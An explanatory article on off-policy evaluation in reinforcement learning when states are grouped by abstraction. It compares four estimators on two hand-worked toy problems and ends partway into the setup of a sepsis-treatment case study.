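# State Abstraction and the Validity of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning

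## Estimating a policy's value from logged data when states are grouped

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using records produced by a different rule. A hospital, for example, might use years of treatment records to judge a new treatment rule. OPE is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions in which each choice affects later situations. State abstraction treats different situations as one, which can shrink a problem from millions of distinct situations to a few hundred. Evaluators often use it in OPE because they have too little data for the level of detail in their records. They then need to know whether an estimate based on the grouped situations still converges to the correct value.

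Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, name advertising, medical treatment and personalized curricula as settings where a bad policy can be costly or dangerous, so users need to predict how well a policy will perform before they use it. Simulation seldom solves this problem, because patients, students and customers are part of the environment and, as Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, accurate simulators of people are hard to build.

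### The decision process and its value

For example, a language-learning app might decide each evening whether to send its user a reminder. The state $S_t$ is everything on record about the user on evening $t$: days since the last lesson, the weekday, the subscription type, and whether the phone's display is in dark mode. The action $A_t$ is to send a reminder or not. The reward $R_t$ is 1 if the user does a lesson that evening and 0 otherwise. The state on the next evening is $S_{t+1}$.

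A Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decision-making, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $d_0$ for the initial state, an expected reward $r(s,a)$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, the earlier history provides no further information about the reward or the next state.

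A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, and the value of a policy is its expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\cdots\right]$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a lesson every evening forever is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes back in several of the formulas below.

Suppose the app has so far flipped a fair coin every evening to decide whether to send a reminder. This rule is the behavior policy $b$, which generated the log. The company is now considering a target policy $\pi$ that sends a reminder with probability 0.8 if the user has gone two or more days without a lesson, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. The company wants to know this policy's value, $J(\pi)$.

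*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses "off-policy" narrowly, to mean that the rule that generated the data differs from the rule under study. Interpreting the estimate causally, as what would happen if the company switched rules, requires further assumptions. One is consistency, which means that the recorded outcome is the outcome of the actions actually taken. Another is sequential exchangeability, which roughly means that the recorded history contains every factor that influenced both the choice of action and what followed from it. This second assumption matters again when the evaluator discards parts of the state.

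The Q-function of the target policy, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected return for a user who starts in state $s$, receives action $a$ that evening, and receives actions chosen by $\pi$ from then on. Averaging it over initial states and over the target policy's first action gives the policy's value, $J(\pi)$.

Coverage is the degree to which the logged data contain the situations that would arise under the target policy, and no method can make up for evidence the log lacks. If the old app had never reminded a user who had been away for two days, the log would contain no evidence about the effect of such a reminder. The coin flip guarantees coverage of single actions, because both actions have positive probability in every state, but a policy very different from the old one may still lead users into states that the log rarely or never records.

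### Four estimators and what each one costs

Sequential importance sampling (SIS) uses the least structure. Write out the probability of a whole trajectory under the target policy, and it is a product of the initial probability $d_0(s_1)$, the policy's action probabilities $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ and the transition probabilities $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. Under the behavior policy the same product appears with $b$ in the place of $\pi$. Dividing one by the other cancels the initial and transition probabilities, which nobody knows, and leaves only ratios of action probabilities. With $\rho(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)/b(a\mid s)$ and trajectories that end after $H$ steps,

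$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_b\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\left(\prod_{j=1}^{t}\rho(S_j,A_j)\right)R_t\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_b$ is an average over the logged data. Consider a user who has been away for a week, gets reminders on two evenings, gets none on the next, and does a lesson on that third evening. The ratios are 0.8/0.5, 0.8/0.5 and 0.2/0.5, so the lesson enters the average with weight $1.6\times1.6\times0.4=1.024$, times the discount.

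Multiplying the ratios across steps can give the weight a very high variance. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a problem that has a single state and two actions, a log of uniformly random choices, and a target policy that always takes the same action. Each ratio is then either 2 or 0. After $H$ steps the weight is $2^H$ with probability $2^{-H}$ and zero otherwise, so its variance is $2^H-1$. At twenty steps, only about one trajectory in a million contributes to the estimate of the last reward, and its weight is about a million. Yet the problem is trivial, because a modest log is enough to estimate the rewards of two actions.

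Jiang and Xie also give the general bound. If no single ratio exceeds $C$, if $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and if the log holds $n$ trajectories, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is at most of the order

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C^{H}}{n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

so the number of trajectories that guarantees a fixed accuracy grows as $C^H$. For the reminder app $C$ is 1.6, and over thirty evenings $C^H$ comes to about 1.3 million. The bound stays harmless if $C$ exceeds 1 by no more than about $1/H$, but that restricts the evaluator to target policies that barely differ from the old one. Normalizing the weights or adding a correction term improves the estimator without removing this exponential dependence. The phenomenon goes by the name "curse of horizon", after Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, who note that over infinite horizons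 the variance may even be unbounded.

Their way out was to reweight the situations in which users find themselves, where SIS reweights whole histories. Under the Markov assumption the reward depends only on the current state and action, so it is enough to know how much more or less often each state-action pair would come up under the target policy than it does in the log. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(S_t=s,A_t=a)$ be the discounted visit frequency under the target policy, and $d^{b}(s,a)$ the frequency in the data. Marginalized importance sampling (MIS) rests on the ratio of the two:

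$$w^{\pi}(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{b}(s,a)},\qquad J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_b\left[w^{\pi}(S,A)\,R\right]$$

The formula assumes that the logged state, action and reward have the same distribution at every time step. In the one-state example, the ratio is 2 for the chosen action and 0 for the other, so it no longer explodes as the horizon grows.

What replaces it is a learning problem. The evaluator can usually look up $\rho$, or estimate it by modeling the old policy. The frequency $d^{\pi}$ depends on where users would end up under a policy that has never run. Algorithms recover the ratio from a balance condition. Visits to any state-action pair consist of starts there and arrivals from elsewhere, so the correct $w$ satisfies, for every function $f$ of state and action,

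$$\mathbb{E}_b[w(S,A)f(S,A)]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid S_1)f(S_1,a)\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_b\Big[w(S,A)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid S')f(S',a')\Big]$$

where $S'$ is the next state. An algorithm searches for the $w$ whose worst violation, over a large class of functions $f$, is as small as possible. That is a minimization wrapped around a maximization, and with neural networks it can be hard to carry out, which in Jiang and Xie's account is part of the reason why practitioners have not taken to MIS. The ratio may also fail to exist. Where the target policy would go and the log never went, the denominator is zero.

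The Q-function always exists, whatever the log looks like. Its use for evaluation is immediate:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid S_1)\,Q^{\pi}(S_1,a)\Big]$$

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates $Q^{\pi}$ by repeated regression. The method exploits the Bellman equation, by which the value of a state-action pair equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of what comes next. Starting from some initial guess $f_0$, round $k$ fits

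$$f_k=\arg\min_{f}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\Big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')f_{k-1}(s',a')\Big)^2$$

over all logged transitions. With $f_0=0$, the first round for the reminder app predicts tonight's lesson from tonight's state and action. The next predicts tonight's lesson plus 0.9 times the predicted chance of one tomorrow, and each further round looks one evening further ahead. With unlimited data, and a separate free number for every state-action pair, the largest error shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ each round, so that fifty rounds at $\gamma=0.9$ leave about half a percent of it.

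When there are many states, estimating a separate value for each state-action pair is impractical, so the evaluator fits a restricted family of functions instead. Jiang and Xie recount a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showing that FQE can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimization, and a one-parameter linear family that contains the true Q-function. The family must also contain the correct target of every intermediate regression, and each target depends on the function from the previous round. Enlarging the family may not solve the problem, because each new function brings a new target that may lie outside the family.

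Doubly robust estimators combine a Q-function with a ratio. The version that Hao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deeply-Abstracted States*, use adds to the Q-function estimate a weighted average of its one-step prediction errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid S_1)Q(S_1,a)\Big]+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_b\Big[w(S,A)\Big(R+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid S')Q(S',a')-Q(S,A)\Big)\Big]$$

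If $Q$ is correct, the inner bracket averages to zero in every state and for every action, and a bad $w$ does no harm. If $w$ is correct, the second term equals exactly the amount by which the first one misses. In general the bias is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_b\big[(w-w^{\pi})\,\delta_Q\big]$$

where $\delta_Q(s,a)$ is the average of that inner bracket at $(s,a)$. Two small errors therefore multiply into a much smaller one. Earlier doubly robust estimators, among them the one that Thomas and Brunskill extended to problems without a known finite horizon, took their weights from SIS and inherited some of its variance. The version above avoids the long products, but the evaluator now has two functions to learn, and the guarantee lapses when both are wrong.

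Methods that avoid the curse of horizon therefore rely on functions defined on the whole state space. Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million states, and a log of a hundred thousand evenings leaves at least nine tenths of them unvisited. Hao and colleagues report that large state spaces also degrade the best current OPE methods in experiments. Evaluators group states to address these problems.

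### Grouping states, and the ways in which grouped states can agree

A state abstraction is a map $\phi$ from the original states to a smaller set of abstract states. It groups original states that map to the same abstract state. *Abstract Reward Processes* (2024), a paper on OPE with grouped states, takes $\phi$ to be a partition of the state space into finitely many disjoint sets. For the reminder app, $\phi$ might keep only the days since the last lesson, capped at two, which leaves three abstract states. When states are images or long medical records, nobody can write the partition by hand, and Hanna's lecture slides on the subject define $\phi$ as the first few layers of a neural network. In both cases, $\phi$ turns a logged transition $(S,A,R,S')$ into $(\phi(S),A,R,\phi(S'))$.

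Grouping states leaves fewer numbers to estimate in OPE, and it can also narrow the gap between the logged data and the target policy. Hao and colleagues observe that two policies can produce trajectories that hardly overlap in the original state space but look much alike after grouping. Whether the estimate is still valid depends on what the states in a group have in common. Each condition in the table requires any two grouped states to agree on a particular quantity for every action $a$. The examples are variations on the reminder app.

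| Condition | What grouped states share | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-irrelevance | $r(s,a)$ | Monday and Friday evenings offer the same chance of a lesson tonight, with or without a reminder, though Friday leads into an idle weekend. |
| Transition-irrelevance | $\sum_{s':\phi(s')=x}P(s'\mid s,a)$ for every abstract state $x$ | Paying and free users move between the idle-day groups with the same probabilities, though a paying user's lesson might count double. |
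| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | Both of the above | Dark-mode and light-mode phones differ neither in tonight's chance of a lesson nor in the idle-day group that follows. |
| $\pi$-irrelevance | $\pi(a\mid s)$ | The new policy reminds with probability 0.8 after three idle days and after ten. |
| $Q$-irrelevance | $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ | One user tends to practice tonight and another tomorrow, and after discounting the totals come out equal. |
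| $\rho$-irrelevance | $\pi(a\mid s)/b(a\mid s)$ | The old policy reminded often on Saturdays and rarely on Sundays, and the new one copies it on both days, so every ratio is 1. |
| $w$-irrelevance | $w^{\pi}(s,a)$ | With or without a reminder, evenings after four idle days and after five would each come up half as often under the new policy as in the log. |

Transition-irrelevance can be a weak condition on its own, because it only constrains the probability of reaching each *group* of states, and the abstraction determines the groups. If all states are merged into one group, the condition holds trivially, since every state leads to that group with probability 1. Adding reward-irrelevance makes the requirement stricter, because it forbids merging states with different rewards. Even together, the two conditions can be easy to satisfy. Jiang and Xie remark that if all rewards are zero, merging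 all states is a perfect bisimulation, however complicated the transitions are.

A grouping that satisfies model-irrelevance and $\pi$-irrelevance also satisfies $Q$-irrelevance. The proof is by induction on the number of steps, following the rounds of FQE. For each action, the one-step value is the expected reward, which is the same for all states in a group. Suppose the $k$-step values are also the same within each group. For each action, grouped states have the same probability of moving to any given group, and the target policy acts the same way in every state of that group, so the $(k+1)$-step values are the same as well. As $k$ grows, these values converge to $Q^{\pi}$, which is therefore also the same within each group.

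Model-irrelevance guarantees equal Q-values within a group only if the target policy acts the same way in every state of that group. In the example, grouping states that differ only in display mode satisfies model-irrelevance, but a target policy that sent reminders only to dark-mode phones would give dark-mode users a different future and therefore different Q-values. Equal Q-values also don't imply model-irrelevance, since the user who practices tonight and the user who practices tomorrow have equal Q-values but different rewards.

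Hao and colleagues add a further condition, backward-model-irrelevance, which applies the idea of model-irrelevance to the process run backwards in time.

Conditions of this type predate their use in OPE. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sets out a hierarchy of them for finding an optimal policy. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman), a short paper on carrying abstractions from one problem to another, summarizes it. From the finest grouping to the coarsest, the hierarchy's five levels preserve the one-step model, the Q-function of every policy, the optimal Q-function, the optimal action and its value, and the optimal action alone. At every level except the last, planning on the grouped states is guaranteed to yield a policy that is optimal in the original problem.

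Evaluation requires less than this hierarchy in that only one policy matters, so the Q-functions of all others may differ within a group. But it also requires more, because a planner can ignore whatever affects only bad actions, which the target policy may take. In a grid world given by Walsh and colleagues, each state records a position, a color and a counter, and one action carries a penalty that depends on the color. That action is never worth taking, so an abstraction that preserves the optimal action and its value can drop the color and keep the position. If the target policy sometimes takes the penalized action, however, dropping the color merges states with different rewards. A grouping that is proven to preserve optimality may therefore be unfit for evaluating the target policy.

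### What it takes for an estimate to stay valid

An estimator on grouped states is valid, or Fisher consistent, if it would equal $J(\pi)$ given infinite data. For this to hold, its formula must still give the true value when it uses the grouped versions of $Q$, $\rho$ or $w$, and those grouped quantities must be recoverable from the data the evaluator actually uses.

Validity doesn't establish how much data an estimator needs. SIS on the original states is valid whenever the old policy gave positive probability to every action the new one might take, but it can still be useless over a long horizon. Jiang and Xie warn that statements about infinite data hide the exponential term that makes it useless.

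Most confusion about abstraction in OPE comes from recoverability, and MIS shows why. Define the ratio for a whole group as the group's total frequency under the target policy over its total frequency in the log:

$$w_{\phi}(x,a)=\frac{\sum_{s:\phi(s)=x}d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\sum_{s:\phi(s)=x}d^{b}(s,a)}$$

The ratio $w_{\phi}$ is a weighted average of the original ratios in the group, so it never exceeds the largest of them. In the MIS formula, each group contributes its ratio times the sum of $d^{b}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over its members. If the members share the same expected reward, that reward factors out of the sum and the logged frequencies cancel against the denominator of $w_{\phi}$, leaving the reward times the group's frequency under the target policy. Adding up the groups and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives $J(\pi)$. The derivation assumes reward-irrelevance but nothing about transitions, so reward-irrelevance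 is enough if the true $w_{\phi}$ is known, for instance from running the target policy in a simulator.

An evaluator with only a log has to estimate $w_{\phi}$, and the grouped log contains only averaged transitions:

$$\bar P(x'\mid x,a)=\sum_{s:\phi(s)=x}\frac{d^{b}(s,a)}{\sum_{\tilde s:\phi(\tilde s)=x}d^{b}(\tilde s,a)}\;\sum_{s':\phi(s')=x'}P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The weights in this average are the proportions in which the *old* policy visited the states in the group. Suppose that evenings after two and after three idle days offer the same chance of a lesson, so the two states can be merged without changing the expected reward. Suppose also that users often delete the app after missing the third evening, but almost never after missing the second. Under the new policy, more users come back after two days and fewer reach the third. The grouped log still gives the deletion rate for the old mixture,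 and more data makes this estimate more precise without correcting it. Transition-irrelevance prevents this error because it requires states in the same group to have equal probabilities of moving to each group, so the average does not depend on the weights.

Reward-irrelevance therefore suffices for the MIS formula, but not for an MIS estimate computed from grouped logs.

The same merger also violates the Markov assumption. If last night's record and tonight's are both in the merged group, the user must be on the third idle day, so the history helps predict the next transition in a way the current abstract state alone cannot. Hao and colleagues call a grouping a Markov state abstraction if, given the current abstract state and action, the earlier history does not help predict the reward or the next abstract state. FQE, MIS and the doubly robust estimator all treat $\phi(S)$ as a state in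 this sense. The evaluator can at least look for dependence on history in the grouped records by checking whether yesterday's abstract state helps predict tomorrow's, given today's abstract state and action.

For SIS, grouping states can distort the ratio of action probabilities. Suppose the old app sent reminders mostly to keen learners and $\phi$ drops keenness. The old policy's probability of sending a reminder, when estimated from grouped records, is then an average over keen and indifferent users that is wrong for both. Reminders look more effective than they are because keen users practice anyway. In Rawat's terms, the log satisfied sequential exchangeability until the evaluator grouped the states, which introduced the confounding. The result depends on what "the data used" includes, because the original ratios remain available if the evaluator stored the original action probabilities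 before discarding the rest of the state.

The condition on the target policy is also a recoverability condition. The regression target in FQE and the balance condition in MIS both contain $\pi(a'\mid S')$. If the evaluator has only $\phi(S')$, it can determine this probability only if it is the same for every state in the group.

Different estimators can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the target policy chooses actions with the same probabilities in every state of a group, and FQE, MIS and the doubly robust estimator each use a table with one entry per abstract state-action pair. Given infinite grouped data with full coverage, all three return the value that $\pi$ would have in a process with the averaged rewards and the averaged transitions $\bar P$. If that value differs from $J(\pi)$, all three have the same error. Double robustness does not remove it, because the Q-function and the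 ratio are computed from the same averages and so are both wrong.

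## Two small decision problems worked by hand

Some estimators remain valid when grouped states have the same rewards, and others when grouped states have the same Q-values. Two examples show the difference. In example A, the grouped states give the same reward but lead to different next states. In example B, they have the same Q-value, but the rewards arrive at different times. All calculations use exact proportions, as if the log were infinitely long, so any error in an estimate comes from the grouping or from how the estimator uses it.

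Episodes last two or three steps, and $\gamma$ is 1. Each step then has its own visit-frequency ratio, without discounting:

$$w_t(s,a)=\frac{\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(S_t=s,A_t=a)}{\mathbb{P}^{b}(S_t=s,A_t=a)},\qquad J(\pi)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_b\left[w_t(S_t,A_t)\,R_t\right]$$

The doubly robust estimator changes accordingly. It starts from the Q-function estimate and adds, for each step, the average over the log of

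$$w_t(S_t,A_t)\,\big(R_t+V(S_{t+1})-Q(S_t,A_t)\big),\qquad V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

with $V=0$ once the episode has ended. Some states offer no choice of action. There the two policies coincide and the ratio $\rho$ is 1.

### Example A: equal rewards, different destinations

An episode starts in state $u$ or state $v$, with probability 1/2 each, and neither state gives a reward. From $u$, action 1 leads to $g$, which gives a reward of 1, and action 0 leads to $z$, which gives a reward of 0. From $v$, action 1 leads to $z$ and action 0 leads to $g$. The episode ends after $g$ or $z$. An example is a clinic with two types of patient and two drugs, where each drug cures a different type and does nothing for the other.

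The behavior policy takes action 1 with probability 0.8 in $u$ and 0.2 in $v$, so it reaches $g$ four times out of five from either start. The target policy takes action 1 with probability 0.9 in both states. It reaches $g$ with probability 0.9 from $u$ and 0.1 from $v$, so its value is

$$J(\pi)=\tfrac12\times0.9+\tfrac12\times0.1=0.5$$

The behavior policy's own value is 0.8, and replacing it would be a serious mistake.

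We now group $u$ and $v$ into one abstract state $x$, as a clinic would if it dropped the patient's type from its records. Reward-irrelevance holds, since both states give zero reward under either action. The target policy also acts the same way in both. Transition-irrelevance fails by the largest possible margin, because action 1 always leads to $g$ from $u$ and never from $v$.

In a hundred episodes that match the probabilities exactly, fifty start in $u$ and fifty in $v$. Of those that start in $u$, forty take action 1 and reach $g$, and ten take action 0 and reach $z$. Of those that start in $v$, ten take action 1 and reach $z$, and forty take action 0 and reach $g$. The grouped log contains only the totals for each action, which are the same for both actions: fifty episodes, of which forty reach $g$.

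The Q-function method, FQE, works backwards from the end. State $g$ has value 1 and $z$ has value 0, so regression on the grouped log gives $Q(x,1)=40/50=0.8$ and $Q(x,0)=0.8$. The target policy's estimated value is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.8=0.8$.

SIS needs the behavior policy's action probabilities. In the grouped log, half of the episodes take action 1, so the grouped ratios are $0.9/0.5=1.8$ for action 1 and $0.1/0.5=0.2$ for action 0. Forty rewarded episodes carry each weight, and the estimate is

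$$\frac{40\times1.8+40\times0.2}{100}=0.8$$

On the original states, the ratios in $u$ are $0.9/0.8=1.125$ for action 1 and $0.1/0.2=0.5$ for action 0. The ratios in $v$ are $0.9/0.2=4.5$ for action 1 and $0.1/0.8=0.125$ for action 0. The only rewarded episodes are the forty with action 1 in $u$ and the forty with action 0 in $v$. SIS with these ratios therefore gives the correct value, $(40\times1.125+40\times0.125)/100=0.5$.

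Hao and colleagues define a grouped ratio as the average of the original ratios, weighted by how often each original state occurs in the log with the given action. For action 1 this gives $0.8\times1.125+0.2\times4.5=1.8$. Using 1.8 in place of both original ratios gives too much weight to the successes in $u$ and too little to the failures in $v$.

MIS weights the reward at $g$ by the ratio of the target policy's visit frequency to the logged one. To learn this ratio from the grouped log, the evaluator uses the averaged transitions to predict how often the target policy visits $g$. Both actions appear to reach $g$ with probability 0.8, so the predicted frequency is 0.8. The logged frequency is also 0.8, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate is $0.8\times1\times1=0.8$.

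The true ratio for $g$ is $0.5/0.8=0.625$, because the target policy reaches $g$ in half of all episodes. With that ratio, MIS returns $0.8\times0.625\times1=0.5$, as reward-irrelevance guarantees. In example A, however, the numerator is the probability of reaching $g$ under the target policy, which equals the policy's value, so anyone who knew the numerator would already have the value MIS is meant to estimate.

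The doubly robust estimator starts from the Q-function estimate of 0.8. The Q-function predicts 0.8 for action 1 in $x$. The next state has value 1 in forty cases and value 0 in ten, so the errors sum to $40\times0.2-10\times0.8=0$. The errors for action 0 also sum to zero. The second step has no errors because the rewards in $g$ and $z$ match the Q-function's predictions. The correction is therefore zero, and the estimate stays at 0.8.

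It would stay there even with the true grouped ratios, which were enough to rescue MIS. A weight that depends only on the abstract state and the action multiplies a sum of errors that is already zero. The correction works only if the weights can tell $u$ from $v$. With the original ratios, the weighted errors per hundred episodes are

$$40(1.125)(0.2)+10(0.5)(-0.8)+10(4.5)(-0.8)+40(0.125)(0.2)=-30$$

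and $0.8-0.3=0.5$. So the guarantee that a correct ratio makes up for a wrong Q-function refers to the ratio on the original states.

FQE, MIS with learned ratios and the doubly robust estimator agree here because they are algebraically equivalent. Hao and colleagues prove that the three coincide in discounted problems when the Q-function and the ratio are linear in the same features, as they are in a table with one entry per state-action pair. Fitting the Q-function makes the product of the prediction error and each feature average to zero, so weighting the errors by a ratio built from the same features gives a correction of exactly zero. This holds in every finite sample where the fit has a unique solution, so running all three estimators provides no more evidence than running one.

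#### No estimator can repair the grouped log

A different problem produces the same grouped log. In this problem, both actions lead to $g$ with probability 0.8 from every starting state, and the behavior policy chooses between them with equal probability. For each action, the log has fifty episodes, forty of which reach $g$. The target policy's true value here is 0.8. Any method that uses only the grouped log must return the same estimate for both problems, and that estimate will be wrong for at least one of them.

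The standard error of SIS with grouped ratios is about 0.08 with a hundred episodes and about 0.008 with ten thousand. As the number of episodes grows, the confidence interval narrows around 0.8 and excludes 0.5 by a wider margin.

An evaluator could not detect the problem from the spread of the weights either. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (Pavse and Hanna, 2023) proves that grouping never increases the variance of the visit-frequency ratios. At the first step of example A, the variance falls from about 1.56 to 0.64, which an evaluator might take for an improvement. An evaluator could detect the problem by checking the original log before grouping $u$ and $v$, since action 1 led to $g$ in all forty cases from $u$ and in none of the ten from $v$.

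#### Why a coin flip would have avoided the error

Suppose the behavior policy takes action 1 with probability $p$ in $u$ and $q$ in $v$. FQE on the grouped log then estimates

$$0.9\,\frac{p}{p+q}+0.1\,\frac{1-q}{(1-p)+(1-q)}$$

and SIS with grouped ratios has the same limit. When $p=q$, both fractions are 1/2 and the estimate is 0.5. With $p=q=0.5$, for instance, a hundred episodes split into four sets of twenty-five, each action leads to $g$ half of the time, and all the estimators give 0.5. Transition-irrelevance still fails, because $u$ and $v$ lead to the same places as before. The condition is sufficient for learning the ratios, but not necessary.

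If instead $p+q=1$, the formula reduces to $p$, which is also the behavior policy's value. With $p=0.8$, the evaluator concludes that the new policy is as good as the old one, although it is much worse. With $p=0.2$, the evaluator misses an improvement from 0.2 to 0.5.

Pavse and Hanna call this dependence on the old policy's mixture of states a shift in transition dynamics. Their formula weights each original state by its share of visits, regardless of the action. In example A, each state's share is one half under both policies, so the formula would give no shift. The weights have to be computed separately for each action, because four fifths of the logged episodes with action 1 started in $u$, whereas only half of such episodes would under the target policy.

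Ignoring the difference between $u$ and $v$ introduces confounding, as dropping keenness did for the reminder app. Hao and colleagues give a one-step example whose state has three independent parts. The first affects only the reward, the second affects only the action, and the third affects both. As in our problem, the target policy does not depend on the state. Their procedure, which alternates between two kinds of grouping, discards the first two parts and keeps the third. The difference between $u$ and $v$ also affects both the action and the reward.

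Reward-irrelevance holds in example A only because the reward arrives one step after the decision. If action 1 in $u$ gave a reward of 1 immediately, with no intermediate state $g$, then $u$ and $v$ would have different rewards for the same action. MIS would place its weights on $x$, where the true grouped ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, and would also return 0.8. The same grouping of the same patients can therefore meet or violate the reward condition, depending on the step at which the log records the outcome.

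### Example B: equal totals at different times

Every episode starts in $s_0$, where the reward is 0. Action 1 leads to $u$, where the reward is 1 and the episode ends. Action 0 leads to $v$, where the reward is 0, and then to $y$, where the reward is 1. The only choice is at $s_0$. The target policy takes action 1 there with probability 0.5, and the behavior policy takes it with probability 0.8. The total reward is 1 in every episode, so the value of any policy is 1.

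We again group $u$ and $v$ into $x$. Both have a Q-value of 1, since $u$ gives a reward of 1 immediately and $v$ gives 0 and then 1, but their immediate rewards and next states differ. Out of a hundred logged episodes, eighty pass through $u$ and twenty through $v$. In the grouped log, the average reward in $x$ is therefore 0.8, and the probability of continuing to $y$ is 0.2.

FQE assigns $y$ a value of 1 and $x$ a value of $0.8+0.2\times1=1$. Both actions at $s_0$ lead to $x$, so the estimate is 1. The averaged reward and the averaged transition are both wrong for the target policy, which would earn 0.5 on average in $x$ and continue to $y$ half of the time. The estimate is still correct, because the target policy's value is also $0.5+0.5\times1=1$. The old mixture overstates the reward in $x$ by 0.3 and understates the expected reward at the next step by the same amount.

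SIS gives action 1 the ratio $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and action 0 the ratio $0.5/0.2=2.5$. The state $s_0$ is in a group of its own, so grouped and original ratios are the same. The estimate is

$$0.8\times0.625\times1+0.2\times2.5\times(0+1)=1$$

MIS with the true grouped ratios goes wrong. Every episode passes through $x$ under either policy, so the ratio for $x$ is 1. The target policy reaches $y$ in half of its episodes and the behavior policy in a fifth, so the ratio for $y$ is $0.5/0.2=2.5$. Together,

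$$\underbrace{1\times0.8}_{\text{reward in }x}+\underbrace{2.5\times0.2}_{\text{reward in }y}=0.8+0.5=1.3$$

No episode under any policy earns the estimated 1.3. The ratio for $y$ correctly raises the later reward to its level under the target policy, but the ratio for $x$ leaves the earlier reward at its level under the behavior policy instead of lowering it to 0.5. If the behavior policy took action 1 with probability $p$, where $0<p<1$, the estimate would be $p+0.5$, which can take any value strictly between 0.5 and 1.5.

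Ratios learned from the grouped log give the right answer because two errors cancel, which happens here because $u$ and $v$ have the same total. The grouped log implies that the target policy also continues from $x$ to $y$ with probability 0.2. The learned ratio for $y$ is therefore $0.2/0.2=1$, while the true ratio is 2.5, and the estimate is $0.8+0.2=1$.

For the doubly robust estimator, the prediction error is zero in every original state. It is $1+0-1=0$ in $u$, $0+1-1=0$ in $v$, and also zero at $s_0$ and $y$. The estimate is therefore 1 whatever ratios are used, including the true grouped ratios, which gave an MIS estimate of 1.3. In example A, the errors canceled only on average within the group, so the correction could not detect the mistake.

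FQE avoids error only because the totals are equal. Suppose $y$ yields a reward of 2 instead of 1. The Q-values of $u$ and $v$ are then 1 and 2, and the true value is $0.5\times1+0.5\times2=1.5$. FQE gives $0.8+0.2\times2=1.2$, as do MIS with learned ratios and the doubly robust estimator with grouped ratios. MIS with true grouped ratios gives $0.8+2.5\times0.2\times2=1.8$. SIS still gives the right answer, $0.8\times0.625\times1+0.2\times2.5\times2=1.5$, because it weights whole episodes and the grouping does not affect the one state where the policies differ.

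### Checking the grouped log for dependence on history

Tests for dependence on history would mislead an evaluator in both examples. They look like a natural safeguard because Hao and colleagues warn that a grouping that fails to preserve the Markov property will cause a large bias.

In example A, the grouped log passes a test of the Markov property. State $x$ occurs only at the start, so there is no earlier history to improve a prediction, and once the episode reaches $g$ or $z$, the reward is fixed regardless of what came before. The logged process is Markov, but its transition probabilities depend on the old policy, and the FQE estimate is still wrong by 0.3.

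The grouped log of example B fails the same test, because in $x$ the previous action reveals whether the reward will be 1 or 0 and whether the episode will continue. FQE still estimates the value exactly.

The table lists the results. Its middle column shows example A with a behavior policy that takes action 1 with probability 0.5 in both states.

| Estimator | Example A | Example A, coin-flip log | Example B |
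|---|---|---|---|
| *True value* | *0.5* | *0.5* | *1* |
| FQE on grouped states | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SIS, grouped ratios | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SIS, original-state ratios | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| MIS, ratios learned from the grouped log | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| MIS, true grouped ratios | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Doubly robust, grouped Q-function and ratios | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |

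## Sepsis treatment: an evaluation before deployment on 750 patient groups

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors in intensive care support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues derived a dosing policy from hospital records and estimated its value without using it to treat anyone (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). Both the policy and the estimate depended on sorting patients into 750 groups.

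### From intensive-care records to a dosing policy

The researchers developed their "AI Clinician" on 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units in Boston, from the public database MIMIC-III. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units, from Philips's eRI database. For each patient they took up to 72 hours of data, divided into four-hour steps, with 48 variables such as age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs received.

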